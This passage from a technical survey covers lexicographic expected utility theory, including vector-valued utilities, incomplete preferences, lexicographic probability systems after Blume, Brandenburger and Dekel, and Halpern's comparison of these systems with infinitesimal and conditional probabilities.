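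Hausner and Wendel had covered hierarchies of this kind in 1952, two years before Hausner's theorem on lotteries. They studied ordered vector spaces, in which adding the same vector to two others, or multiplying both by the same positive number, preserves their ranking. They showed that any such space can be written as a set of lexicographically ordered vectors, possibly with infinitely many entries. The levels can form any linear order, even one with no first level, but the levels at which a vector has non-zero entries must be well-ordered, so any two vectors have a first entry at which they differ.

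McCarthy and colleagues extend this result from vector spaces to convex sets, which are sets that contain every mixture of their members. They show that preferences over a convex set have a lexicographic representation with linear levels exactly when they satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence. They also prove that every possible ordering of levels occurs for some agent. For example, an agent's levels could be ordered like the rational numbers, with another level between any two. The rule for changing the units of a finite hierarchy also holds for convex sets.

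### Conditions that keep the number finite

Blume and colleagues report that Fishburn added an axiom that limits the hierarchy to finitely many levels. Nakamura objects that this axiom doesn't refer directly to the agent's preferences between lotteries, and he replaces it with a condition that does.

Nakamura's condition for a limit of n levels applies to any n + 2 lotteries in descending order of preference, x₁ ≻ x₂ ≻ … ≻ xₙ₊₂. Suppose that every mixture of x₁ and x₃ is better than x₂, however little weight x₁ has, and that the same holds for each later set of three consecutive lotteries up to xₙ₋₁, xₙ, xₙ₊₁. Each of the first n steps down then has absolute priority over the next one among them. The condition requires that some mixture of xₙ and xₙ₊₂ be worse than xₙ₊₁. Preferences satisfy this condition together with completeness, transitivity, and independence for both preference and indifference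 if and only if the agent needs at most n linear levels.

For n = 1, the condition is half of the Archimedean axiom, and independence supplies the other half. The agent with infinitely many levels violates the condition for every n on the sure outcomes 1, 2, 3 and so on. This agent prefers any mixture of outcomes 1 and 3 to outcome 2, because the mixture includes some chance of outcome 1, and the same holds at every later step.

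Infinitely many outcomes don't by themselves require many levels. One of Nakamura's examples is an agent who ranks gambles over a range of money amounts by their average payoff and, if the averages are equal, prefers the smaller variance. Variance is not linear in probability, but among gambles with the same average, a smaller variance means a smaller average squared payoff, which is linear. So the agent needs two linear levels, the average payoff and minus the average squared payoff. A sure 100 dollars and an even chance of 0 or 200 dollars tie on the first level. Their values on the second are −10,000 and −20,000, so the agent takes the sure 100.

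Herzberg (2009), in *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory*, gives a condition under which the structure is especially simple. Suppose that the Archimedean axiom holds for all lotteries over a set of ordinary outcomes, and that there is one further outcome x that is incommensurably better. This means that any chance of x, even combined with the worst ordinary outcome, is better than every ordinary outcome. With completeness, transitivity and independence, two levels are then enough, however many ordinary outcomes there are. A lottery that yields x with probability p and otherwise an ordinary lottery y gets the vector

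(p, (1 − p)·u(y))

where u is the usual von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. The proof uses the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem directly and needs no general theory of ordered spaces.

Herzberg's main historical example is Pascal's wager, the argument that one should seek God because even a small chance of salvation is worth more than any earthly good. An agent with these preferences first maximises the chance of salvation and considers earthly goods only to break ties. Each additional outcome that is incommensurably better than everything below it adds a level. Herzberg suggests military strategy as an example, since a commander might risk nearly everything to win a war and risk all supplies to conserve manpower. The ruin example has two levels, like Pascal's wager, but one outcome is incommensurably worse than the others instead of better.

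### Weakening independence

Nakamura's main theorem concerns agents who violate independence. Suppose someone ranks gambles by average payoff and breaks ties by the average distance of the payoff from that average, preferring a smaller distance. Gamble P pays 60 or 340 dollars with equal chances, and gamble Q pays 100 dollars with probability ¾ and 500 dollars with probability ¼. Both pay 200 dollars on average. The average distance from 200 is 140 for P and 150 for Q, so this person prefers P.

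If each gamble is mixed half and half with a sure 120 dollars, both mixtures pay 160 dollars on average. The average distance from 160 is 90 for the mixture with P and 85 for the mixture with Q, so the preference reverses and independence fails. The average distance from a fixed amount is linear in probability, but mixing in the sure 120 dollars changes the average from which this person measures distance.

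Nakamura calls such levels quasilinear, because each one is linear along mixtures of lotteries that tie on all the higher levels. He replaces independence with betweenness, which requires that if p is better than q, every mixture of the two ranks strictly between them. P and Q satisfy this, since all their mixtures have the same average payoff and an average distance between 140 and 150. He also keeps a weak form of independence. If x is better than y and y is better than z, and some mixture of x and z is better than y, then an even mixture of x and z must be better than an even mixture of y and z. A mirror-image requirement applies when some mixture of x and z is worse than y. Together with completeness, transitivity and a somewhat different condition on chains, these axioms hold exactly when at most n quasilinear levels represent the preferences. Preferences can therefore have a hierarchy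 of levels without full independence, but the lower levels are then no longer expected utilities.

### Agents who cannot always compare

A lexicographic order ranks every pair of vectors, so a single vector utility can't represent an agent who is sometimes unable to compare two lotteries, but a family of vector utilities can. The agent likes p at least as much as q exactly when every member of the family ranks p at least as high as q. McCarthy and colleagues prove that, for transitive preferences, the necessary and sufficient condition for such a representation is again the strong form of independence, which covers weak preference and works in both directions. Their proof shows that the agent's incomplete ranking consists of exactly the comparisons shared by all its complete extensions that satisfy independence, and each of these extensions has a lexicographic representation.

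McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019), in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, give the example of a person who values fame, love and money. She gives each bundle two scores, one that counts fame twice as much as love and one that counts love twice as much as fame. She prefers one bundle to another if it does at least as well on both scores and better on at least one, and money matters only if the bundles tie on both. She can't compare one unit of fame with one unit of love, because each is ahead on one score. She prefers two units of fame to one unit of love, and no amount of money makes up for the loss of either. Two rankings with three levels each together represent her preferences. One ranks bundles by the first score, then the second, then money, and the other swaps the two scores.

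Incompleteness is also a reason not to assume continuity. When preferences are complete and satisfy independence, the Archimedean axiom is equivalent to mixture continuity, which says that if every mixture of x and y that gives x some weight is better than z, then y is at least as good as z. McCarthy and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that the two conditions are no longer equivalent when preferences are incomplete. An agent who satisfies independence and both conditions can compare any two lotteries that are each comparable with a third. But someone may think that careers in law and music are both better than unemployment without being able to rank the two careers. Since the two conditions rest on nearly the same intuition, McCarthy and colleagues suggest that the intuition may be unreliable.

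*Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* shows that, even when an agent's preferences are incomplete, a family of real-valued linear functions can represent them only if they satisfy mixture continuity. The person who values fame, love and money violates this condition. She prefers any chance of fame, with nothing otherwise, to a dollar, but she prefers a dollar to nothing.

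Pedersen and Alexander assume even less than a transitive ranking. They consider an agent that has compared some gambles, where each comparison commits it to exchanging one gamble for another. Roughly, the comparisons are coherent if no combination of these exchanges leaves the agent with a clear loss, or leaves it no better off in any state when it strictly preferred at least one of the exchanges. Any coherent set of comparisons can be extended to a coherent complete ranking, and the proof does not require the Archimedean axiom.

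Chipman's result has a counterpart for incomplete preferences. McCarthy and colleagues prove that every transitive ranking, complete or not, can be represented by a family of lexicographic vectors, even if the ranking violates independence. If it satisfies independence, the levels can be linear in probability.

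## Lexicographic probabilities: one utility function, ranked beliefs

The lotteries discussed so far have known probabilities. In most decisions, an agent has to judge how likely things are, and the standard theory derives its probabilities, like its utilities, from its preferences. Without the Archimedean axiom, an agent's beliefs can form a hierarchy of levels even if its utility function is ordinary. Such an agent may regard an event as so unlikely that its consequences never outweigh those of more probable events, but still use them to break ties.

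### Acts and states

The statistician Francis Anscombe and the game theorist Robert Aumann published the usual framework in 1963. It starts from a finite set of states, each of which settles everything the agent is uncertain about, such as which horse wins a race. An event is a set of states. An act assigns a lottery to every state. For example, a ticket might pay 10 dollars if the favourite wins and give a coin toss for 10 dollars if any other horse wins. The probabilities are known for the coin toss but not for the race. Mixing two acts means mixing the lotteries they assign to each state. Completeness, transitivity, independence and the Archimedean axiom then apply to acts as they do to lotteries.

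The theory also needs a definition of preference given an event. An agent prefers x to y given the event S if it prefers x to an act that yields what y yields in S and what x yields everywhere else. By independence, the preference would be the same if the two acts shared any other lotteries outside S. An event is null if, given that event, the agent is indifferent between all acts.

Two further axioms complete the list. Nontriviality requires that the agent prefer some act to some other. State independence requires that it rank any two lotteries the same way given every state that isn't null. An agent satisfies all six axioms if and only if there are a utility function u on lotteries, linear as before, and a probability distribution p on states such that

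x ≻ y exactly when Σ p(ω)·u(x(ω)) > Σ p(ω)·u(y(ω)),

where the sums run over all states ω, and x(ω) is the lottery that x yields in state ω. The agent's preferences determine p completely and determine u up to its zero and unit. An event has probability zero exactly when it is null.

### The trouble with null events

Molnar (2017), in *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility*, describes a bet on a fair die. The agent pays 1,000 dollars if the die lands on one of its edges and nothing otherwise. Taking the bet cannot make the agent better off and might make it worse off. But if the agent assigns probability zero to an edge landing, accepting and refusing have the same expected utility, so the standard theory allows the agent to accept.

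In *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty* (1991), Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel set out to remove two defects of the standard theory. The first, illustrated by Molnar's bet, is a failure of admissibility: the agent may choose an act even though another does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. The second is that conditional probabilities are undefined after an event of probability zero. If the die does land on an edge, the agent may have to bet on which edge it was, but the usual formula for a conditional probability would require dividing by zero. Both defects arise because, given a null event, the agent is indifferent between all acts.

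Neither defect is visible in the agent's preferences alone. Blume and colleagues prove that order and independence imply a version of Savage's sure-thing principle: if the states are divided into several events, and the agent likes x at least as much as y given each event and prefers x given at least one, then it prefers x overall. An agent for whom edges are null satisfies this principle, because given an edge it is indifferent between losing 1,000 dollars and losing nothing. The failure appears only when one compares this indifference with the utility function, which is lower for a loss of 1,000 dollars than for no loss.

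A simple remedy is to extend state independence to every state, null or not. Together with nontriviality, this makes every state's probability positive, so the agent refuses Molnar's bet and has a conditional probability for every event. But then no state can be infinitely more likely than another, and the agent must trade off gains in any state against losses in any other. Blume and colleagues consider this too restrictive, especially for games, where the states are the other players' strategies. Hyogo (2009) makes the same point in *A Survey on Axiomatic Development of Lexicographic Expected Utility*, noting that an agent with no null states can't be certain which strategies the others will play.

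### The theorem

Blume and colleagues instead weaken the Archimedean axiom so that it applies only within a single state. If the agent prefers x to y and y to z given some state ω, then given ω the agent also prefers some mixture of x and z to y, and y to some other mixture of x and z. They leave completeness, transitivity, independence, nontriviality and state independence unchanged.

Within a single state, an act is just a lottery, so the weakened axiom requires ordinary von Neumann–Morgenstern preferences between lotteries. The agent who puts avoiding ruin before money violates the axiom, because that priority applies to lotteries within any state. The axiom allows strict priorities only between states.

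A lexicographic probability system, or LPS, is a list (p₁, …, p_K) of probability distributions on the same states. The axioms hold if and only if there are a single utility function u and an LPS such that x ≻ y exactly when

(Σ p₁(ω)·u(x(ω)), …, Σ p_K(ω)·u(x(ω)))

ranks above the corresponding vector for y in the lexicographic order. The agent first compares expected utilities under p₁, and it uses p₂ only if they are equal, and so on. In a companion paper on games, *Lexicographic probabilities and equilibrium refinements*, the same three authors describe p₁ as a player's primary theory of how others will play and p₂ as a secondary theory. An event is null exactly when every distribution in the list gives it probability zero.

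The number of levels never has to exceed the number of states. Hausner's bound was one less than the number of outcomes because probabilities have to add up to 1, a constraint that doesn't apply to the utilities an act yields in different states. Some agents need as many levels as there are states. The economist David Kelsey studied one that can rank the states by likelihood but has no probabilities for them. It compares two acts by their utilities in the most likely state, then, if these are equal, in the next most likely, and so on. Blume and colleagues point out in their 1989 overview that this is an LPS in which each distribution puts all its weight on one state.

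The proof turns acts into lists of utilities and then applies Hausner's theorem. Given any one state, the agent's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so a utility function represents them, and state independence allows the same function u for every state. The proof scales u to lie between 0 and 1 and replaces each act with the list of its utilities in each state. With three states, an act might become (1, 0, 0.5). The preferences over these lists are complete and transitive and satisfy independence, so by Hausner's theorem a vector of linear functions represents them. Each linear function is a weighted sum of the entries, with one weight per state.

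The last step is to turn the weights into probabilities. No weight on level one can be negative, since a better outcome in that state would then make the act worse. On a lower level, a state can have a negative weight only if a higher level gives it a positive one. Adding large enough multiples of the higher levels then removes the negative weight without changing any preference. For example, if the weights are (½, ½, 0) on level one and (½, −½, 1) on level two, adding level one to level two gives (1, 0, 1), and dividing by the total gives the distribution (½, 0, ½).

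The same freedom limits how much the probabilities on lower levels mean. Listing p₁ twice lengthens an LPS without changing the preferences, so the uniqueness result covers only systems of the shortest possible length. Among these, the preferences determine p₁ completely, but p₂ can be replaced by any distribution of the form a·p₁ + b·p₂, where b is positive and a may be negative. The same rule applies to each later level, except that the sum may include every level above it. All levels share one utility function, which is unique up to the choice of zero and unit.

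If one drops the Archimedean axiom within states as well, both kinds of hierarchy appear together. Fishburn and LaValle axiomatise this more general case, in which utilities are vectors and subjective probabilities are matrices. According to *Lexicographic State-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility* (LaValle and Fishburn 1991), nullity also becomes lexicographic, so a state need not be simply null or not null.

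### Faces, edges and corners

Blume and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a die that can land on any of its 6 faces, 12 edges or 8 corners, which gives 26 states. The agent's utility equals money. The agent's p₁ gives each face probability 1/6, and p₂ gives each edge probability 1/12. Neither distribution gives any weight to the corners, so landing on a corner is a null event.

One bet pays v dollars if the die lands on face 1. The other pays 1 dollar if the die lands on face 2 or on any edge. The table shows the expected utility of each bet at each level for three values of v.

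| v | Face 1 bet (level one, level two) | Face 2 or edge bet (level one, level two) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | (0.1650, 0) | (0.1667, 1) | Face 2 or edge |
| 1.00 | (0.1667, 0) | (0.1667, 1) | Face 2 or edge |
| 1.01 | (0.1683, 0) | (0.1667, 1) | Face 1 |

The agent chooses the first bet whenever v is above 1 and the second whenever v is 1 or less, so no value of v makes it indifferent. If edges had a tiny probability ε on level one and the faces shared the rest equally, the agent would be indifferent at some v slightly above 1.

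These preferences violate the full Archimedean axiom. Set v = 1. The agent then prefers the bet on face 2 or an edge to the bet on face 1, and the bet on face 1 to no bet. The axiom requires that, for some c below 1, the agent prefer a mixture that yields the bet on face 2 or an edge with probability c, and otherwise nothing, to the bet on face 1. But this mixture is worth c/6 on level one, which is below 1/6 for every c below 1, so no such mixture beats the bet on face 1.

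Landing on an edge is not null, but it is infinitely less likely than landing on a face. The agent would accept a bet that pays a cent if the die lands on face 1 and loses a million dollars if it lands on an edge, because the bet is worth 0.01/6 on level one and refusing it is worth 0. An agent with ranked utilities does almost the opposite, giving up any amount of money to reduce the chance of ruin. Both agents violate the Archimedean axiom, but ranked beliefs put the improbable disaster on a lower level, while ranked utilities put avoiding it on the highest. Molnar draws a similar contrast when he describes someone who wouldn't stake their life against a penny at ordinary odds, but would risk catastrophe for a small reward if the odds in their favour were literally infinite.

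If we give the agent a third distribution, p₃, with probability 1/8 for each corner, then landing on a corner is infinitely less likely than landing on an edge, and no event is null any more.

### Admissibility without null events

With the third level, the die agent satisfies the stronger form of state independence, which covers every state. Blume and colleagues show that if this form replaces the original one, the theorem holds with the added condition that each state has positive probability on at least one level. A state's probability on level one may still be zero, which the standard theory does not allow.

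Admissibility follows. Suppose that x yields at least as much utility as y in every state, and more in state ω. Then the expected utility of x is at least that of y on every level, and strictly greater on the first level that gives ω positive probability. The agent therefore prefers x.

With p₁, p₂ and p₃, the agent refuses Molnar's bet because taking it and refusing it both have value 0 on level one, but on level two taking it is worth −1,000 dollars and refusing it is worth 0. The agent would also refuse a bet that costs one cent if the die lands on a corner, because that bet has negative value on level three. Under the standard theory, an agent is sure to refuse both bets only if it gives positive probability to at least one edge and at least one corner.

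Admissibility rules out only acts that are worse than an alternative in some states and better in none. If the bet paid a cent on any face, admissibility would no longer rule it out, and the agent would take it, as it takes the million-dollar bet. Admissibility makes the agent take account of every state, but doesn't require it to give an unlikely state enough weight to outweigh a likely one.

### Belief after a surprise

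Under Blume and colleagues' rule, an agent who learns that an event S has occurred goes through the distributions in order, discards those that give S probability zero, and conditions the rest on S in the usual way. The result is a list of distributions on S, with at least one member because every state has positive probability in at least one of the original distributions. The table applies the rule to the die agent with three levels.

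| What the agent learns | New level one | New level two |
|---|---|---|
| The die landed on an even face | 1/3 each for faces 2, 4 and 6 | None |
| The die landed on an edge | 1/12 for each edge | None |
| The die landed on face 1 or an edge | Face 1 for certain | 1/12 for each edge |
| The die did not land on a face | 1/12 for each edge | 1/8 for each corner |

The new list, together with the same utility function, represents the agent's preferences given S. If two acts agree outside S, the states outside S contribute equally to both expected utilities at each level, so only the sums over S can differ. Where a distribution gives S probability zero, both sums are zero, and the level can't affect the comparison. On every other level, dividing both sums by the probability of S turns them into conditional expected utilities without changing which is larger.

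Conditioning can therefore move a lower level of beliefs up to level one. Before the roll, the agent would accept a loss of any size if the die lands on an edge in exchange for a cent if it lands on face 1. Once the agent learns that the die landed on an edge, the edges are on level one, and the agent weighs gains on one edge against losses on another using ordinary probabilities.

Having a belief after every event also matters for an agent that plans ahead. Blume and colleagues show that if the agent can choose separately what to do in each event in a division of the states, order and independence ensure that an optimal plan is also optimal given each event. But under the standard theory, every continuation is optimal after a null event, so the result gives no guidance after such events. With ranked beliefs and no null events, the agent maximises lexicographic expected utility after every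 event, including those with probability zero on level one. Backward induction in games, which works out the last choice first, depends on such beliefs.

### When the distributions overlap

For the die, the levels of the LPS rank events by likelihood, with everything on level one infinitely more likely than everything that appears only on level two. This is not true of every LPS. Showing why requires a definition of "infinitely more likely" in terms of preferences.

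Let S and T be disjoint events, with S nonempty. Blume and colleagues say that S is infinitely more likely than T if, whenever the agent strictly prefers x to y given S, it also strictly prefers x to y given S or T, whatever the two acts yield on T. If the agent is indifferent between x and y given S, their outcomes on T can still break the tie. If T is null, such an agent remains indifferent given S or T, because outcomes on T cannot affect its preference.

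Their example is a coin that can land on heads, tails or its edge. Written in that order, the agent's beliefs are

p₁ = (½, ½, 0) and p₂ = (½, 0, ½).

The second level of this system came from the negative weight above. Heads and tails are each infinitely more likely than the edge. If two acts differ only on heads and the edge, for instance, any difference in utility on heads decides between them, because p₁ gives weight to heads and none to the edge.

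Now consider heads and tails together. Let x yield utility 2 on heads and 0 otherwise, and let y yield 1 on heads, 1 on tails and 0 on the edge. Both have expected utility 1 on level one. On level two x has 1 and y has ½, so the agent prefers x. It also prefers x given heads or tails. If y instead yields 2 on the edge, its value on level two rises to 1.5 and the agent prefers y. The outcome on the edge can therefore override a strict preference given heads or tails, so heads-or-tails is not infinitely more likely than the edge, even though p₁ gives the edge probability zero and heads and tails are each infinitely more likely than the edge.

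The reversal happens because heads has positive probability under both p₁ and p₂. Combining the two distributions with weight 0.999 on p₁ and 0.001 on p₂ gives heads probability 0.5, tails 0.4995 and the edge 0.0005. The agent then believes heads is more likely than tails by exactly the probability of the edge. Its preference for x over the original y depends on that difference alone, so a gain on the edge can reverse it.

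Rewriting the beliefs leaves heads on both levels in every LPS of the shortest length. Every permitted replacement for p₂ has the form a·p₁ + b·p₂ with a + b = 1, and it gives heads probability ½ because p₁ and p₂ both do. With the die, replacing p₂ by an even mixture of p₁ and p₂ would put faces on both levels, but the preferences would still have a representation that keeps faces and edges on separate levels.

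### Systems with disjoint supports

The support of a distribution is the set of states to which it gives positive probability. Blume and colleagues find an axiom that ensures that the supports of the distributions do not overlap. It requires that one can divide the states into groups Π₁, …, Π_K with two properties:

1. Given any one group, the agent's preferences satisfy the full Archimedean axiom.
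2. Π₁ is infinitely more likely than Π₂, Π₂ is infinitely more likely than Π₃, and so on.

This axiom is weaker than the Archimedean axiom, which is the special case with a single group, and stronger than the version that applies only within single states. The coin agent violates it. Heads and tails would have to be in the same group, because neither is infinitely more likely than the other. Putting the edge in that group violates the first condition, and putting it in its own group violates the second.

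Given the other axioms, including state independence for every state, the new axiom holds exactly when the agent's beliefs form an LPS with disjoint supports, and Π_k is the support of p_k. Blume and colleagues call this a lexicographic conditional probability system. All its distributions are unique, not just the first. S is then infinitely more likely than T exactly when every level that gives S positive probability comes before every level that gives T positive probability. For the die, "face 1 or a corner" is not infinitely more likely than "an edge", because two acts may tie on face 1 and differ on a corner, and a difference on an edge would outweigh the difference on the corner.

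These systems also have a natural interpretation in terms of learning. The distribution p₁ is the agent's initial belief, and p₂ is what it would believe if it learned that nothing in the support of p₁ had happened. If it then learned that nothing in the support of p₂ had happened either, its belief would be p₃. The coin agent's p₂ can't be a belief of this kind, because it gives heads probability ½ and heads is already in the support of p₁.

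One can describe the coin agent's beliefs in this way by adding a state. Suppose someone might toss the coin dishonestly so that it is bound to land on heads. With the states in the order honest heads, tails, edge and dishonest heads, the beliefs are (½, ½, 0, 0) on level one and (0, 0, ½, ½) on level two. The two levels have disjoint supports, and they give the same ranking of bets on heads, tails and the edge as the original beliefs.

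Blume and colleagues don't conclude from this that disjoint systems are enough. Bets on honest heads against dishonest heads would reveal the agent's probabilities for the two states, but nobody can make such bets if nobody can tell the two apart. Their framework also assumes the agent can compare every act that assigns lotteries to states, including acts that pay differently on the two kinds of heads. So an observer who adds the hidden state has to attribute beliefs to the agent that the agent's choices can't confirm.

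In later work on games, Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler required essentially disjoint supports. Dekel, Friedenberg and Siniscalchi (2016), in *Lexicographic Beliefs and Assumption*, object that this restriction has no compelling behavioural rationale. The coin example backs their objection, because a preference for heads over tails that matters only as a tie-breaker isn't obviously irrational, and only the stronger axiom rules it out.

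### Unknown states and infinitely many states

The 1991 theorem requires finitely many states, and an observer has to know them. Hyogo describes a model he developed with Youichiro Higashi for an agent whose states are private. The agent ranks menus, knowing that it will later choose an option from one of them, and its preferences reveal which future tastes it considers possible.

In Hyogo's example, a woman who used to love peanut butter has become allergic to it. She prefers a menu with peanut butter and an orange that has a 90 percent chance of being sweet to a menu with the orange alone, in case the allergy goes away. But she prefers a menu with a better orange alone to both, however small the improvement. Her primary hypothesis is that the allergy will last, which makes the two menus with the original orange equally good, so her secondary hypothesis, that it will disappear, breaks the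 tie. Her preferences are not continuous, because as the improvement shrinks to zero, the menu with the better orange approaches the menu with the original orange alone, which ranks below the menu with peanut butter. Higashi and Hyogo require continuity only for sets of menus that the agent finds equally good, and they obtain a single set of private states with a ranked list of weights on them.

In Leonard Savage's framework, acts assign outcomes directly to states, without lotteries of known probability, and there must be infinitely many states. The sixth of his seven axioms, a continuity axiom, takes the place of the Archimedean axiom. It requires that if f is better than g, then for any outcome k the states can be divided into finitely many events, each so improbable that f remains better than g when k is substituted on any one of them in either act. Ranked beliefs violate this axiom.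 Suppose that f and g have equal expected utility on level one and f has higher expected utility on level two. In any finite division, at least one event has positive probability on level one, and replacing f's outcomes on that event with a terrible one makes f worse than g.

In *Generalized Subjective Lexicographic Expected Utility Representation*, Cruz Sanchez (2016) keeps the sixth axiom but applies it event by event, much as Blume and colleagues apply the Archimedean axiom state by state. For each event A, the agent has a separate preference relation that describes what it would prefer if informed that A had occurred, and each relation satisfies versions of Savage's axioms. Cruz Sanchez proves that the events fall into classes. Two events in the same class have comparable likelihood, and an event in a lower class is null relative to any event in a higher one. Each class has its own utility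 function, and each event has its own probability measure.

The result generalizes the 1991 theorem by allowing infinitely many levels and by letting the utility functions on different levels reflect different attitudes to risk, though they rank sure outcomes the same way. An agent might be more cautious about catastrophes that it considers infinitely unlikely than about everyday risks. Irving LaValle and Peter Fishburn had already extended ranked beliefs to infinite state sets, but only with finitely many levels, as Cruz Sanchez notes.

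To get this generality, Cruz Sanchez assumes the lexicographic order, which Blume and colleagues derive by weakening the Archimedean axiom. One of his axioms is that the agent's overall preference follows the lexicographic rule across a suitable family of events. He acknowledges this and leaves open how to derive the order from the hierarchy of classes that his other axioms produce.

He does show that one can recover the informed preferences from the agent's overall preference. The agent prefers f to g when informed of A if it prefers f to g given A in Savage's sense and this preference survives small changes of the kind in the sixth axiom. A preference that rests on a lower-level tie-breaker doesn't survive them, so it counts as indifference. The informed preference therefore reflects only the highest level on which A has positive probability, whereas Blume and colleagues' conditioning rule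 also keeps the lower levels.

Molnar instead weakens the sixth axiom, allowing a division into countably many events rather than finitely many. He claims that the resulting preferences maximise expected utility with probabilities that may be infinitesimal. His short proof enlarges the set of states by a general method and then treats the enlarged set as if it were the original, a step that needs more justification than he gives.

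## Infinitesimals, conditional probabilities and matrices: other forms of the same structure

Ranked lists of distributions are one way to describe beliefs that violate the Archimedean axiom. Another is a single distribution whose values may be infinitesimal, like Molnar's. A third, which goes back to Karl Popper and the statistician Bruno de Finetti, treats conditional probability as basic, so that an event V can have a probability given U even if U has probability zero. Halpern (2010), in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, worked out when these descriptions are equivalent, which depends on how many states there are and on whether small differences in likelihood can break ties.

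### One infinitesimal in place of a ranking

An infinitesimal is a positive number smaller than every positive real number. The reals contain none, but we can add one, ε, and calculate with it by the usual rules. To compare two numbers, we look at the lowest power of ε where their coefficients differ, so 2 + 3ε is larger than 2 + ε, and both exceed 1.999 + 1,000ε. This is the lexicographic order on the coefficients. Among the reals, enough copies of any positive number add up to more than any other number. The Archimedean axiom is named after this property, which fails once we add ε, because no finite number of copies of ε adds up to 1.

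A two-level system (p₁, p₂) translates into the single distribution (1 − ε)·p₁ + ε·p₂, and a three-level system into (1 − ε − ε²)·p₁ + ε·p₂ + ε²·p₃. In the two-level case, if the expected utilities of two acts differ by d₁ under p₁ and by d₂ under p₂, they differ by (1 − ε)·d₁ + ε·d₂ under the combined distribution. If d₁ isn't zero, this difference has the sign of d₁, because the infinitesimal terms are too small to change it. If d₁ is zero, the difference has the sign of d₂. The same holds for any other positive infinitesimal, such as 7ε or ε², so the choice of ε does not affect the agent's preferences.

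For example, suppose that a card is either red or black, with p₁ = (½, ½) and p₂ = (1, 0). The agent considers red more likely than black, but the difference matters only for breaking ties. The combined distribution gives red probability ½ + ½ε and black probability ½ − ½ε.

| Bet | Ranked beliefs | One infinitesimal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if red | (0.5, 1) | 0.5 + 0.5ε |
| 1 if black | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 − 0.5ε |
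| 1.01 if black | (0.505, 0) | 0.505 − 0.505ε |

Both columns put the third bet first, the first bet second and the second bet last.

In their 1991 paper, Blume and colleagues prove that the axioms for ranked beliefs without null events hold exactly when the agent has a real-valued utility function and a single distribution of this kind that gives every state positive probability. The preferences determine these probabilities up to infinitesimal differences. Conditioning requires only ordinary division. The die agent with three levels gives each edge probability ε/12, so if it learns that the die landed on an edge, it gives each edge probability (ε/12)/ε = 1/12. If it learns only that the die landed on face 1 or an edge, the edges together get a probability of about 6ε and face 1 gets the rest.

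### Finitely and infinitely many states

Halpern calls two representations equivalent if they rank all bets with real-valued payoffs in the same way. He proves that with finitely many states, every lexicographic system is equivalent to an infinitesimal distribution, and vice versa.

An infinitesimal distribution that gives red probability ½ + ε and black ½ − ε can be turned into the ranked list (½, ½) followed by (1, 0). The first entry is the nearest real-valued distribution. Subtracting (1 − 2ε) times that entry from the original leaves 2ε for red and 0 for black, which is 2ε times the second entry. Subtracting all of (½, ½) would leave −ε for black, which can't be a probability.

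With infinitely many states, every lexicographic system, even one with infinitely many levels, still has an equivalent infinitesimal distribution. But some infinitesimal distributions have no equivalent lexicographic system. In one of Halpern's examples, an agent thinks every natural number is equally likely to come up in a random draw, and can bet on any finite set of numbers or on all the numbers outside a finite set. Giving each number an infinitesimal probability ε captures these beliefs. A set of five numbers then has probability 5ε, and everything outside that set has probability 1 − 5ε.

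No ranked list of ordinary distributions does the same. Since the agent is indifferent between equal bets on any two numbers, every level must give all numbers the same probability. If that probability were positive, a large enough finite set of numbers would have total probability above 1. So every level gives each number probability zero, and the agent would be indifferent between a free bet on the number 3 and no bet.

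One might blame this on the draw's failure to be countably additive. Countable additivity requires that the probability of an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events equal the sum of their probabilities, and an equal draw from the natural numbers violates it. But infinitesimal distributions remain more general when countable additivity holds. In Halpern's second example, the states w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on have the probabilities

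½ + ε, ¼ − ε, ⅛ + ε/2, 1/16 − ε/2, 1/32 + ε/4, 1/64 − ε/4, …

Under these probabilities, a sure payoff of 1 is worth 4ε more than a payoff of 4 on w₂, 8ε more than a payoff of 16 on w₄, and 16ε more than a payoff of 64 on w₆. Each advantage is twice the one before. A lexicographic system with the same preferences would have to reproduce this doubling on every level, and on some level the advantages would be positive. But on a level with ordinary probabilities, the value of a sure payoff of 1 can exceed that of a bet without losses by at most 1, and the doubling advantages would eventually exceed 1.

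Infinite sums of probabilities also need a convention once infinitesimals are allowed. The partial sums ½, ¾, ⅞ and so on no longer have 1 as their least upper bound, because 1 − ε is also above all of them. Halpern adds up the coefficients of each power of ε separately, so the sum is still 1, but this makes preferences jump in the limit. Suppose w₁ has probability ⅓ − ε, w₂ has ⅓ + ε, and the remaining states have 1/6, 1/12, 1/24 and so on. The agent prefers a bet on w₁ to a bet on any finite number of the remaining states, but prefers a bet on all of them to a bet on w₁. Lexicographic systems allow the same jump.

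### Conditional probability as the starting point

Conditional probabilities P(V | U) must satisfy three rules. First, P(U | U) = 1. Second, given U, the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add. Third, if V is part of X and X is part of U, then P(V | U) = P(V | X)·P(X | U). A Popper space also requires that if the agent can condition on U, it can condition on any event that contains U and on any part of U that has positive probability given U.

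A lexicographic system determines conditional probabilities, because P(V | U) is the probability of V given U on the first level that gives U positive probability. With finitely many states, conditional probabilities also determine a lexicographic system. Its first level is the distribution conditional on the set of all states, and each later level is the distribution conditional on the states outside the supports of the earlier levels, so the levels have disjoint supports. Halpern, extending a proof by the economist Peter Hammond, shows that with finitely many states exactly one system with disjoint supports corresponds to each Popper space.

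Popper spaces therefore cannot represent agents whose levels must overlap, such as the one betting on the red or black card, who prefers a payoff of 1 on red to a payoff of 1 on black, but prefers any payoff above 1 on black to a payoff of 1 on red. If P(red) is ½, the conditional probabilities give no reason to prefer red, because given red the card is certainly red and given black it is certainly black. If P(red) is above ½, some payoff slightly above 1 on black is worth less than 1 on red. Halpern concludes that no conditional probability space on two states leads to these preferences.

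Vann McGee proved in 1994 that Popper spaces correspond to infinitesimal distributions, and wrote that "these two approaches amount to the same thing". Halpern proves essentially the same correspondence but rejects that conclusion. The correspondence treats two infinitesimal distributions as one whenever all their conditional probabilities are infinitely close, so it does not distinguish the agent who slightly favours red from one who gives both colours exactly ½. The two agents choose differently when offered equal bets on red and black.

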